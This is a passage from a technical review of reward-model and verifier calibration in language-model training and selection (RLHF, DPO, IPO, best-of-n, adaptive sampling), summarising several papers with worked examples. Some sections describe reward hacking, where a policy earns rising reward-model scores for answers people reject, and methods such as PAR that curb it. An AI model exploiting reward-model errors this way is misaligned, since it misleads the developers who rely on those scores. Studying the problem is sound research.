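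The guarantee still holds, because it covers only rules based on the prediction itself, and the category is extra information. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) separate the loss due to miscalibration from the loss that remains after calibration because the model gives the same prediction to cases with different true probabilities. They call the source of the second loss grouping loss. Here all of the avoidable loss comes from grouping loss, so recalibration based on the confidence alone cannot remove it. In their experiments on language tasks, estimates of the two losses showed when training beyond recalibration was worthwhile.

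The direct remedy is to calibrate within each category. Multicalibration extends this to many overlapping groups, such as long coding questions or questions in Spanish, and requires the predictions to match the frequencies in all of them. The difficulty is getting enough labelled data. A developer needs about 650 labelled verdicts from a category to tell a true rate of 82% from a threshold of 85% with reasonable confidence. Each further category needs its own labels, although overlapping groups can share them where they overlap.

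### Learning probabilities first or building in the costs

A developer who knows how serious each kind of mistake is could also penalise the more serious ones more heavily during training. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) argues for learning the probabilities without these penalties first, and accounting for the seriousness of mistakes afterwards.

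The two approaches can look equivalent. Accepting a wrong verdict costs 0.85 more than reviewing it, and reviewing a right verdict wastes 0.15. If training gives wrong verdicts a weight of 0.85 and right ones a weight of 0.15, the best output for a verdict with probability q of being right is:

output = 0.15q / (0.15q + 0.85(1 − q))

At q = 0.85 the output is exactly 0.5, so a developer who accepts at 0.5 or more makes the same choices as before. But the output is no longer a probability. A verdict that is right 90% of the time gets 0.61, which would mislead a second team that weighs errors differently if they read it as the chance that the verdict is right. They could undo the weighting if they knew the weights, so at this point no information has been lost.

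Gans attributes the damage to what the model learns. Training usually limits complexity, for example by penalising large weights or stopping early, which pulls predictions towards the middle. If building the costs into training reduces the reward for telling cases apart, a model may give nearly the same output for verdicts of 98% and 82%, and no later threshold can separate them. In the coding and creative-writing example, this would raise the average cost from 0.085 to 0.10.

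He proves a general version under three main assumptions:

- Training behaves as if it balanced the value of more informative predictions against a cost of learning them.
- Building in the costs makes extra information less valuable to the training process, and the reduction is greater for more informative predictions.
- The models that result from the two kinds of training can be ranked by informativeness, so that one model's predictions are a version of the other's pulled towards the average.

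The model trained on plain probabilities is then at least as good for every decision about the same yes-or-no outcome. More widely spread calibrated predictions can't hurt a user who responds to them optimally, since the user can always treat different predictions alike. This matters most when costs change. If the price of a review falls from 0.15 to 0.05, the developer can raise the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 without retraining.

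The second assumption is the weak point. Gans shows that it holds for the usual weighted training penalty only if neither weight exceeds 1. Weights of 0.85 and 0.15 meet this condition, but weights of 5.67 and 1 don't, even though the ratio of costs is the same. With the larger weights, building in the costs could make the model more informative. The scale matters because the training penalty grows or shrinks with the weights while the learning cost stays the same. Small weights weaken the whole training signal, and some of the damage in the theorem may come from that rather than from the costs. Gans says that such comparisons should keep the overall scale fixed. The theorem is a good reason to prefer plain probabilities when several teams share a model or their costs may change, but it doesn't establish how much a real reward model would lose by building in the costs.

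Giving users probabilities also requires them to apply the right threshold. Gans notes that people may find probabilities hard to use, in which case building in the costs can work better because it does the calculation for them.

People do not necessarily learn good judgement from calibrated probabilities. In a preregistered experiment with 300 novices, *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) compared three ways of presenting the output of an image classifier that recognised cancerous blood cells with 94% accuracy. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only yes-or-no classifications. Participants then judged new images without the AI. Only the group that had seen the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated, with its calibration error falling from 0.063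 to 0.041, where zero is perfect. Accuracy rose by roughly three points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. The test measured what participants had learned, not how well they would decide with the probabilities in front of them.

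## What happens to a language model trained on miscalibrated preferences?

RLHF with a KL penalty depends on how far apart the reward model's scores are, as well as their order, so a miscalibrated reward model can change what the language model learns. A developer can cancel a uniform stretch of all the scores by adjusting beta, the weight of the KL penalty, but no value of beta fixes a reward model that is overconfident on some prompts and calibrated on others. Both results follow mathematically from the training objective. It is less clear how much uneven miscalibration harms real language models, because the best-known experiments compare reward models that differ in several ways at once.

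### Reward scale and beta

For each prompt, training looks for the language model that maximises

average reward − beta × KL

The KL term is the average of log(new(y) / old(y)) over the new model's answers, where old(y) and new(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training. It is zero if training changes nothing, and a larger beta keeps the new model closer to the old one.

Both terms average over the same answers, so they combine into the average of r(y) − beta × log(new(y) / old(y)). This is largest when

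new(y) = old(y) × exp(r(y) / beta) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Any other language model falls short of the maximum by beta times its KL distance from this solution. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

new(A) / new(B) = old(A) / old(B) × exp((r_A − r_B) / beta)

The solution depends only on the gap between scores divided by beta, so doubling both the scores and beta does not change it. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt has no effect either. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) tested one such shift, subtracting a reference score for each prompt, and found that on its own it did not change the results of RLHF.

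Suppose answer A's true reward is 2 higher than answer B's, and the old model was equally likely to give either answer. With a beta of 1, the new model favours A by exp(2), or 7.4 to 1, and gives it 88% of the time. A reward model that doubles every gap would raise this to 98%. Setting beta to 2 cancels the doubling on every prompt, which brings A back to 88% in this example.

A developer could find the right beta without knowing that the reward model is overconfident, by training language models with several values and comparing them by human votes. Comparing them by the reward model's own scores would always favor the smallest beta, because it gives the highest average score.

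### Overconfidence on some prompts only

Now suppose two prompts each have a true gap of 2, but the reward model gives a gap of 4 on the first and the correct gap of 2 on the second. The old model is again equally likely to give either answer. If trained on the true scores with a beta of 1, the new model would give the better answer 88% of the time on both prompts.

| Beta used in training | Better answer, first prompt | Better answer, second prompt |
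|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 88% |
| 1.4 | 95% | 81% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% |

The right beta is 2 for the first prompt and 1 for the second, so no single value is right for both. The best compromise is about 1.4, as measured by the objective with the true scores and a beta of 1.

Giving the better answer 98% of the time on the first prompt raises the average true reward from 1.76 to 1.96, if the worse answer counts as zero. But the KL distance from the old model also rises, from 0.33 to 0.60, and the penalty for that distance increases by more than the reward. Developers include the penalty because a language model that drifts far from its starting point can lose abilities or produce answers that the reward model scores inaccurately. When overconfidence is uneven across prompts, much of that drift occurs on prompts where it adds little reward.

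The damage is greater when the reward model also has the order wrong. If it scores the worse answer higher by 1, a language model trained with a beta of 1 gives that answer 73% of the time. If the gap is 4, it does so 98% of the time. Raising beta would limit the mistake but also weaken what the language model learns from prompts the reward model scores correctly.

All these figures describe the exact solution. Real training usually stops before reaching it, and what the language model learns on one prompt also affects its answers to others.

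### When the predicted preference approaches certainty

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a predicted preference of 99% corresponds to a score gap of 4.6, 99.9% to a gap of 6.9, and 100% to an infinite gap. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out two consequences.

Small changes near certainty count as much in training as large changes near 50%. Raising a predicted preference from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the implied reward gap, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. If people always prefer A to B, the KL penalty also can't keep B's probability above zero, however large its weight beta is, because the implied gap is infinite and dividing it by beta leaves it infinite.

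Samples of votes are unanimous more often than the preferences they are drawn from. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider a pair where 80% of people prefer A. With three votes, there is a 51% chance that all three go to A, and with only one vote the sample is always unanimous. When every vote goes to A, its observed frequency is 100%, and a model that fits this frequency perfectly never gives B. A model fitted to the true preference, with a beta of 1 and equal starting odds, would give B 20% of the time.

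The argument applies most directly to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same penalty as reward-model training, but its score gap is beta times the change in the log-odds between the two answers. If the data record only one choice per pair, the objective does not stop the language model from moving ever further from the rejected answer.

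Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think that RLHF with a separate reward model suffers less from this problem. To fit unanimous labels exactly, a reward model would need infinite gaps between its scores. In practice it underfits the labels, partly because developers regularise it, and this keeps the gaps finite and the KL penalty effective. By this argument, a reward model that fits its training labels less closely can be better for training a language model.

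Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the score with the average probability that an answer beats others drawn from the training data. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the gap stays bounded. In the two-answer case, with opponents drawn equally from both answers and an answer beating its own copy half the time, the solution is

new(A) / new(B) = old(A) / old(B) × exp((p − 0.5) / beta)

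where p is the predicted preference for A. Suppose a developer sets beta separately for each method so that a predicted preference of 80% leads the language model to give A 80% of the time. If the prediction rises to 100%, the ordinary objective gives A every time, while IPO gives it 91% of the time. IPO limits the damage from overconfidence, but 91% is still too high if the true preference is 80%. Training on the share of people who chose each answer, instead of a single choice, attacks the problem at its source.

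The practical version of IPO pulls the log-odds towards a finite target instead of rewarding ever larger gaps. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that it has a single solution if the comparisons cover every answer the language model could give, and they tested it on small artificial problems with a few options. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that real datasets leave most answers out. The IPO penalty controls the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, but not either probability itself. If both fall from 10% to 1%, their ratio stays the same, but 18 percentage points of probability move to answers that nobody compared, which is the kind of drift the KL penalty was supposed to prevent.

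With IPO, the result also depends on which answers serve as opponents, because an answer's average chance of winning depends on the answers it is compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the solution as a function of the preferences, how the comparisons are sampled and the starting model. Two developers with perfectly calibrated preferences could therefore train different language models just by sampling different opponents.

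### An experiment that used only the order

The derivations don't show how much these effects matter in practice. A large test from September 2024 can't fully answer this because its design excludes the most relevant effect. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. They wanted to find which measurements of a reward model predict how much people like the language model trained with it. They turned the results into a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations.

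Frick and colleagues collected 8,000 prompts, most of them from users of the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and drew 16 answers to each from the Llama model they were going to train. Each reward model scored all 16. Its top-scoring answer became the chosen answer, and the answer at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one, with the same rank used for every reward model. They then trained one copy of Llama on each set of pairs with DPO and put the trained models on Chatbot Arena for six days, where users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which models they were comparing.

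The best copy, trained with the reward model Athene-RM-70B, scored 1216 on the site's rating scale, and the worst scored 1172. With that difference, the best copy would win about 56% of direct comparisons with the worst. The untrained model scored 1178, and four of the nine copies scored slightly below it, though by less than the margin of error.

Accuracy on human preference data best predicted these ratings. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the final ratings, but with only nine models, this is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Two measures of confidence predicted the ratings less well. They measure how confidently and correctly a reward model ranks 20 chatbots overall. The benchmark's Brier score also evaluates the ranking of chatbots, so none of these measures tests whether the reward model's probabilities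 match votes on individual pairs.

Even a proper calibration measure could not have shown a direct effect here, because each reward model influenced training only by ranking the 16 answers. Doubling its scores, or applying any other correction that preserves their order, would have produced the same 8,000 training pairs. Calibration could have correlated with the ratings only if it also correlated with something else, such as accuracy. The experiment supports accuracy as a guide for this kind of DPO training, but it provides no evidence on whether better probabilities help when the size of the scores matters.

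### Training on the scores themselves

In on-policy training, the language model writes new answers as it learns, and each one receives a score. Training uses these scores directly to update the model. The most common method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raises the probability of answers that score better than expected.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared the benchmark's scores with performance in both uses of a reward model. For best-of-n, they used each of 113 reward models to pick from 16 answers by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that had not yet gone through preference training. The benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with performance on tasks such as maths, coding and factual questions. This result is encouraging for accuracy, though best-of-n depends only on how the reward model orders the answers.

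The results were different with PPO. Malik and colleagues used it to train the same language model with each of 17 reward models, at a beta of 0.05. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Poor reward models produced poor results, but those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 all led to about the same performance as DPO, provided they suited the language model.

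How well the reward model suited the training setup mattered more than its benchmark score. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models than the language model being trained, such as a reward model built on Llama Instruct for a Tulu language model. It also dropped when the reward model had been trained on a different kind of prompt. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely helped, and lowering beta to 0.0325 didn't close the gap. Such mismatches could make a reward model inaccurate, miscalibrated or both on the answers it scores during training, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

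The Ties category of RewardBench 2, where questions have several equally correct answers, comes closest to testing calibration. For example, if the question is "Name a color of the rainbow", a good reward model should score "red" and "green" about the same and both well above a wrong answer. The category score therefore depends partly on the size of the gaps between scores. It correlated less with best-of-n performance than most other categories did, but Malik and colleagues note that none of their tasks requires this skill. Testing whether the language model still gives varied correct answers after training would be more informative.

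Results from Malik and colleagues complicate the advice to stop reward-model training early. Eight of their 18 best reward models were trained on their data twice, and some of these also did well in PPO. A second pass should widen the score gaps and so increase overconfidence. If it did, the harm did not outweigh the benefits, but the researchers selected models by accuracy and did not compare their calibration.

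Work on individual users' preferences has also found weak links between benchmarks and training results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks by how well their rankings of reward models matched the rankings after PPO. The best had a rank correlation of 0.37, and the others had 0.14 and 0.03.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

The formula for the new policy describes where training would end. Developers usually stop well before that, so how fast the language model improves also matters. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this speed depends on reward variance, which is how widely the scores vary across the answers the language model is likely to give.

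On-policy training learns from differences in score between answers. If all likely answers get nearly the same score, the language model gets almost no information about which ones to favour. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance of these scores raised to the power −1/3, so this minimum time doubles if the variance falls to an eighth of its value.

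Even an accurate reward model can make training slow, because accuracy depends on the order of the scores and not on the size of the gaps between them. Suppose a language model gives three answers equally often, and their scores are 0, 1 and 2, with a variance of 0.67. Changing the scores to 0, 0.1 and 0.2 keeps the order but reduces the variance to 0.0067, and the minimum training time grows more than fourfold. With only one prompt, a developer could undo this by multiplying the scores by ten. If the reward model shrinks the gaps on some prompts and not on others, no single multiplier can restore them all.

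To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on prompts from UltraFeedback. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human preferences to supply the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's judgements, varying how many of the training answers came from Pythia itself, and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards while keeping their order. They normalised all the scores so that differences in overall scale could not affect the comparison.

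| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Trained on half Pythia's answers | 0.555 | 64% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with squeezed gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward led to much slower improvement than less accurate reward models. Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts, while accuracy on Pythia's answers had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Six models is a small sample, and one was artificial, but this is direct evidence that changing the scores without changing their order can alter on-policy training.

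This experiment does not show that calibration helps. For about the first two passes, one of the trained reward models improved the language model faster than the true reward did, even though the true reward had the correct gaps by definition. Longer training reversed some of this advantage, because the language model's true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell when the language model exploited mistakes in the trained reward model. Language models trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with less drift from their starting point.

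In a second experiment with four public reward models and several language models, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but those gains did not carry over to the true reward because that reward model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed from one language model to another.

These results suggest a possible conflict between calibration and training speed. Temperature scaling would have no effect in this set-up, since normalisation removes any uniform change of scale. A more flexible recalibration could shrink the gaps between the scores of common answers that people like about equally. This would improve the probabilities but give the language model a weaker signal about those answers. The weaker signal may be acceptable where there is little to gain, but Razin and colleagues did not test this.

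### Using predicted preferences as rewards

Some developers change the scores on purpose before training. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes Preference as Reward (PAR), which sets each answer's reward to the predicted probability that the answer beats a reference answer from the starting model. Answers to the same prompt keep their order, but no reward can exceed 1, so very high scores bring little extra reward.

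Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, was trained with PPO on UltraFeedback and compared with the version from before this training on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. An LLM judge chose the better answer, with a correction for answer length.

| Reward used in PPO | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Score standardised by its running mean and spread | 0.03% |
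| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

With the original scores, the language model earned higher and higher rewards for answers that lost almost every comparison. PAR prevented this. Two authors also compared 200 pairs of answers from a related run and preferred the trained model's answer in 70.0% and 71.5% of them, close to an LLM judge's 68.5%.

The rescaled score in the third row did nearly as well as PAR, although rescaling leaves the relative sizes of the gaps between scores almost unchanged at any moment. This may be because shrinking the rewards has the same effect on the solution as raising beta. Fu and colleagues used a very small beta of 0.005, so if the scores span 20 points, squeezing them into a range of 1 is equivalent to raising beta to 0.1. In a separate test, they found that raising beta from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. Much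 of PAR's advantage over the original scores may therefore come from a stronger effective penalty, and a smaller part from the shape of the curve.

Fu and colleagues emphasise another cause. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, which is harder when rewards are very large. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. Its benefit was also less evident with the language model Qwen3-4B-Base, where training on the original scores never collapsed. Across their experiments, PAR had little effect on the best version reached during training, and mainly gave developers more time to stop before performance fell.

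PAR uses the reward model's probabilities without correcting their errors. If two answers are truly 1 and 2 points better than the reference, their rewards should be 0.73 and 0.88, a difference of 0.15. A reward model that quadruples every gap gives 0.982 and 0.9997, a difference of only 0.02. Overconfidence therefore weakens the signal between good answers, and changing beta can no longer cancel this effect exactly, because the sigmoid curve compresses the gaps by different amounts.

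The reference score used as the zero point also matters. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* uses a related curve, the logarithm of the probability, and finds no benefit when every prompt has the same reference score. If that score is too low for a prompt, the curve flattens before the language model has learned much. If it is too high, the curve is almost straight and has almost no effect.

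Fu and colleagues also report that the predicted preferences matched the actual win rates well until the language model began to exploit the reward model. A growing gap between the two could therefore serve as a warning during training, if people keep judging the language model's latest answers.

### Feedback from an LLM judge

*Calibrating the Evaluator* (Liu, 2026) claims more direct evidence that calibrated feedback helps. In the study, an agent chooses among 11 prompting strategies, such as working step by step, and an LLM judge compares the resulting answer with one from a fixed strategy. A win makes the agent more likely to reuse that strategy and a loss makes it less likely, but the study doesn't train a language model's weights.

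Liu is concerned that the judge's tastes carry over from one kind of task to another. To measure this coupling, he trained the agent on text tasks and then on descriptions of visual tasks, and compared its final mix of strategies with the mix it learned from the visual tasks alone. He also ran the test with the order reversed. In the calibrated version, the judge gave a probability instead of naming a winner, and the agent made larger changes when the judge was more confident. Text-to-visual coupling fell by 20% and visual-to-text coupling fell by 49%, averaged over five random seeds.

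The paper is inconsistent about which models produced these numbers. Its abstract and conclusion name DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent's language model and GLM5.2 as the judge, but the description of the experiment names DeepSeek-chat and GPT-4o. Other passages put the reduction at 23% to 31%.

The design would be a problem even without these contradictions, because the calibrated version changed three things at once. It had a different prompt, a recalibration step based on only ten recent judgements, and a different rule for updating the strategies' weights. Under the standard rule, a win adds 8% to a strategy's weight, so a weight of 0.09 grows by 0.007. Under the calibrated rule, a fully confident win adds 0.08, about eleven times as much, before the weights are scaled to add up to one. The standard rule also changes a weight twice as much after a win as after a loss. When Liu made those changes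 equal, the reductions fell to 14% and 21%, and the other differences between the versions remained.

Liu attributes the improvement to cautious updates after uncertain verdicts, which made up about 31% of the total. That is plausible, but uncalibrated probabilities near 50% would also lead to cautious updates. The study reports neither the judge's calibration error nor its agreement with human votes, so it doesn't show that better calibration reduced the coupling. Lower coupling also doesn't necessarily mean better answers, and Liu did not measure answer quality.

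## What goes wrong when a miscalibrated model picks, stops or escalates?

A system can use predictions about its answers to pick one of several, to stop generating more, or to pass a case to a stronger model or a person. Picking the best answer requires only that the scores put the answers in the right order, while stopping and escalating require accurate probabilities. Picking can make those probabilities inaccurate, because confidence that is right for answers in general can be far too high for the ones the system picks.

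Most experiments on these decisions use questions with a known correct answer, because correctness is easier to check than preference. Their models therefore predict whether an answer is correct, not whether people will like it. The same arithmetic applies to preferences, but the effects may differ in size.

### Confidence in the winning answer

*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested a verifier, a model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers' company, StartLux, developed it from a language model with 9 billion parameters. Of the individual answers to which the verifier gave a confidence of 80% to 90%, 92% were correct, so it was underconfident. The researchers then drew 32 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Only 78% of the selected answers in the same confidence range were correct, so the same verifier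 was overconfident about them.

One cause is that prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose the answers that score 0.85 are split evenly between easy prompts, where 95% are right, and hard prompts, where 75% are right. Overall, 85% are right, so the score is calibrated.

With 32 answers to each prompt, an answer that scores 0.85 wins only if the other 31 all score lower. If 88.5% of the answers to an easy prompt score below 0.85, the chance of this is 0.885³¹, or about 2.3%. If 95% of the answers to a hard prompt score below 0.85, the chance is 0.95³¹, or about 20%. Nine in ten winners at 0.85 therefore come from hard prompts, and 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 95% = 77% of winners at that score are right. Under the same assumptions, 84% are right with 4 answers per prompt and 80% with 16.

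This makes the confidence attached to the winner wrong, but it doesn't make the picks worse. Best-of-32 can still find a right answer far more often than a single draw would, and on easy prompts the winner usually scores above 0.85.

Zhuang and colleagues prove that accuracy at a given score cannot rise as the number of candidates grows, if answers to easier prompts tend to score higher and, at the same score, are right at least as often as answers to harder prompts. They checked the second assumption using the average score of the competing candidates as a proxy for how easy the prompt was. Among answers scoring between 0.8 and 0.9, 75.6% were right when the competitors' average was low, 93.4% when it was in the middle and 98.3% when it was high. These results fit the assumption but don't prove it, because the average is only a proxy for easiness.

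The proof treats the candidates for a given prompt as independent draws. If all prompts were equally hard, the other candidates' scores would carry no information about the winner, and selection would not change its calibration. Noisy scores alone therefore can't cause the problem in this setup.

Even after each verifier was recalibrated on individual answers, its confidence in the answer picked as the best of 16 was too high in 111 of 113 combinations of a verifier and a language model. This overconfidence grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs that varied that number.

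### Calibrating the winners

The remedy is to collect labels for the answers that the selection procedure picks, instead of for individual answers regardless of selection. Zhuang and colleagues call this policy-aware calibration. A developer runs the complete procedure on questions with known answers and fits the correction to the answers it returns.

For best-of-n, the correction changes the winner's confidence but not which candidate wins. A logistic regression combines the winner's original confidence, the average score of all the candidates and the number of candidates into one probability, and isotonic regression then adjusts that probability to the observed frequencies. The average score helps because it separates easy prompts from hard ones. If a winner scores 0.85 and its competitors average 0.3, the prompt is probably hard, and the corrected confidence should be lower than if the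 competitors had averaged 0.8.

In best-of-n tests on datasets the verifiers had not trained on, confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.8 to 14.6 percentage points after ordinary recalibration. After policy-aware calibration, the gap ranged from −1.2 to +0.3 points. Across 184 settings, including some with systems that escalate, policy-aware calibration left no gap larger than 2.7 points in either direction.

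These figures come from a company testing its own method, and they depend on having labels for the kind of question the correction will be used on. When Zhuang and colleagues fitted the correction on one set of questions and used it on new datasets, up to 6.1 points of overconfidence remained. The correction can also need refitting for a new language model or a different number of candidates. Correcting preference predictions would require human votes on winning answers, which this study did not collect.

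### Deciding how many answers to draw

Drawing 64 answers to every question wastes effort on the easy ones. A developer who knows the chance p that a single answer will be right can calculate how many to draw. The chance that n independent answers are all wrong is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have at least one right answer with probability C, the developer needs

n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

rounded up. For C = 99%, the numbers rise steeply as questions get harder:

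| Chance that one answer is right | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 |
| 50% | 7 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |

Overestimating p, the chance that a single answer is right, can lead a developer to draw too few answers. If a model predicts 50% and the truth is 10%, the developer draws 7 answers expecting a 99% chance of getting a right one, but the actual chance is 52%. If the model predicts 10% and the truth is 50%, the developer only wastes 37 draws. Even a correct p only makes it likely that the set contains a right answer, and the system still has to find it.

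*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) took p from process reward models, which score a solution after each step. Developers often treat this score as the probability that the language model will reach a correct final answer from that step. To test this, the researchers had language models finish the same partial solutions repeatedly and counted how often they reached a correct answer.

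The scores were too optimistic. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading open process reward model, had an ECE of 0.10 to 0.28 on the competition problems of MATH500, depending on which of six language models wrote the solutions. On the harder AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, its ECE was 0.24 to 0.51. Part of the difficulty is that a strong language model is more likely than a weak one to complete a partial solution correctly, and the process reward model has no information about which model will continue it.

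To correct the miscalibration, Park and colleagues measured success rates for the language model in use on 500 training questions. They replaced the final layer of the process reward model with one that outputs low, middle and high estimates of the success rate. The low estimate is the 10% quantile, which the true success rate should fall below in only one case in ten. For this estimate, training penalises an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. This technique, called quantile regression, suits the sampling rule because overestimates do more damage than underestimates.

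With the middle estimate, the ECE fell to between 0.09 and 0.15 on MATH500 and to 0.10 or less on AIME. The lowest value, 0.004, was easier to reach because it came from Llama-3.2-1B, which solves so few AIME problems that a prediction near zero is nearly always accurate. Temperature scaling and other corrections that apply one curve to every score did worse on AIME because the overestimates varied from problem to problem.

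Park and colleagues then used the low estimate to set the number of answers, with a maximum of 64 and a target of 99%. The original process reward model still picked the winner. Results for four of the language models on MATH500 were as follows:

| Language model | One answer | Always 64 answers | Adaptive, uncalibrated | Adaptive, calibrated | Average draws, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
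| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% | 62.2% | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 15 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 20 |

The uncalibrated scores were so high that the rule drew only one answer to almost every question, which eliminated the benefit of best-of-n. With calibrated scores, the rule kept most of the benefit with a fraction of the compute, and it drew roughly four times as many answers for the hardest MATH500 problems as for the easiest.

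Two features of the test make calibration look better. First, the system sets the number of draws before the language model has written any steps. A model that learned to judge steps may give an empty solution a meaningless score, which may be part of why the uncalibrated version failed. Second, the test uses 64 draws as the comparison. Accuracy rises more slowly as draws accumulate, so a fixed 15 draws per question would be a fairer comparison for the Qwen result in the third row.

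On AIME, the calibrated rule drew between 91% and 100% of the maximum of 64 samples, so it saved little computation. Drawing that many is sensible for hard questions. Compared with always drawing 64, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 18.9% for one language model and fell from 26.7% to 18.0% for another. With only 60 problems, differences of this size are weak evidence that the rule affected accuracy.

The rule also has a formal guarantee, but it is weaker than the 99% target suggests. The rule may draw too few answers when the low estimate is too high, so even with no maximum number of answers, the guaranteed chance of having a right one is at most 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%.

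### Caution without new data

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the error of a process reward model into two parts. Suppose the model predicts an 80% chance of success, but the strong language model that produced its training data would succeed 70% of the time and the weaker one now in use only 40%. Of the 40-point error, 10 points come from the process reward model itself and 30 from the change of language model.

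Their method, BayesianPRM, trains 20 scoring heads on top of one shared model. A small network, trained on data that the heads did not train on, learns how much weight to give each head for a given partial solution. A second step multiplies each head's weight by exp(−r / 0.05), where r is the head's prediction, and rescales the weights to add up to one. This gives more weight to heads with lower predictions. If two heads start with equal weights and predict 0.8 and 0.7, this step lowers the combined estimate from 0.75 to 0.71.

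The second step is a crude correction for a change of language model, because it lowers the estimate only where the heads disagree. If all 20 heads predict 0.8 and the true rate is 0.4, the estimate stays at 0.8. Park and colleagues measure the new language model's success rate directly, which takes more work but doesn't depend on disagreement between heads.

On four benchmarks of questions about images, BayesianPRM reduced the average ECE from 0.257 to 0.186, which is still a large error. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 56.5% with the best of 16 answers, and from 54.9% to 56.1% when the system chose how many answers to draw, up to 16. A single answer was right 51.8% of the time. With the best of 16, the gains on two benchmarks (3.3 and 1.9 points) were clearly larger than the variation between training runs, but the gains on the other two (0.6 and 0.4 points) were smaller.

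The standard process reward model lost almost no accuracy when it was used to set the number of draws, so uncalibrated scores do not always cause the collapse that Park and colleagues saw. Because the main results list accuracy but not the number of draws, they do not show whether better calibration saved any computation.

Best-of-16 uses only the order of the answers' scores, so its improvement must come from a change in that order. BayesianPRM can change it directly, by trusting different heads on different solutions. With process reward models, a correction that preserves the order of the step scores can also change which answer is picked. Qiao and colleagues score a whole answer by averaging over its steps, and averages depend on the size of the scores. Suppose one answer has step scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and another has 0.72 and 0.72. The second wins with an average of 0.72 against 0.70.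 If a correction for overestimation squares every step score, the order of the steps stays the same, but the first answer now wins by 0.53 to 0.52.

### Picking with a reward temperature

Best-of-n always picks the answer with the highest reward model score. A less strict rule draws k answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r / T), where r is the answer's score and T is the reward temperature. As T approaches zero, the rule becomes best-of-k, and at a very high T, all k answers are almost equally likely to be picked. With scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the top answer is picked 64% of the time at T = 1 and 46% at T = 2.

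Under this rule, the size of the gaps between scores matters, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving T. With very many candidates, the picks follow the same distribution as the exact solution of KL-penalized RLHF, with T in place of beta. As with beta, no single T can correct overconfidence that affects only some prompts.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analysed the rule in a simplified setting where answers are numbers. The judge's score for an answer is minus the squared distance from the value the judge favours, which may differ from the correct value.

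An intermediate temperature can be best, as a small example shows. Suppose the correct value is 0 and the language model's answers are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score is highest at 1. A random answer has an average squared error of 1. With a huge number of candidates, best-of-k picks an answer almost exactly at 1, so its squared error is also about 1. At T = 2, the picks have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5, so the average squared error falls to 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. Doubling the judge's scores without changing T raises it to 0.78.

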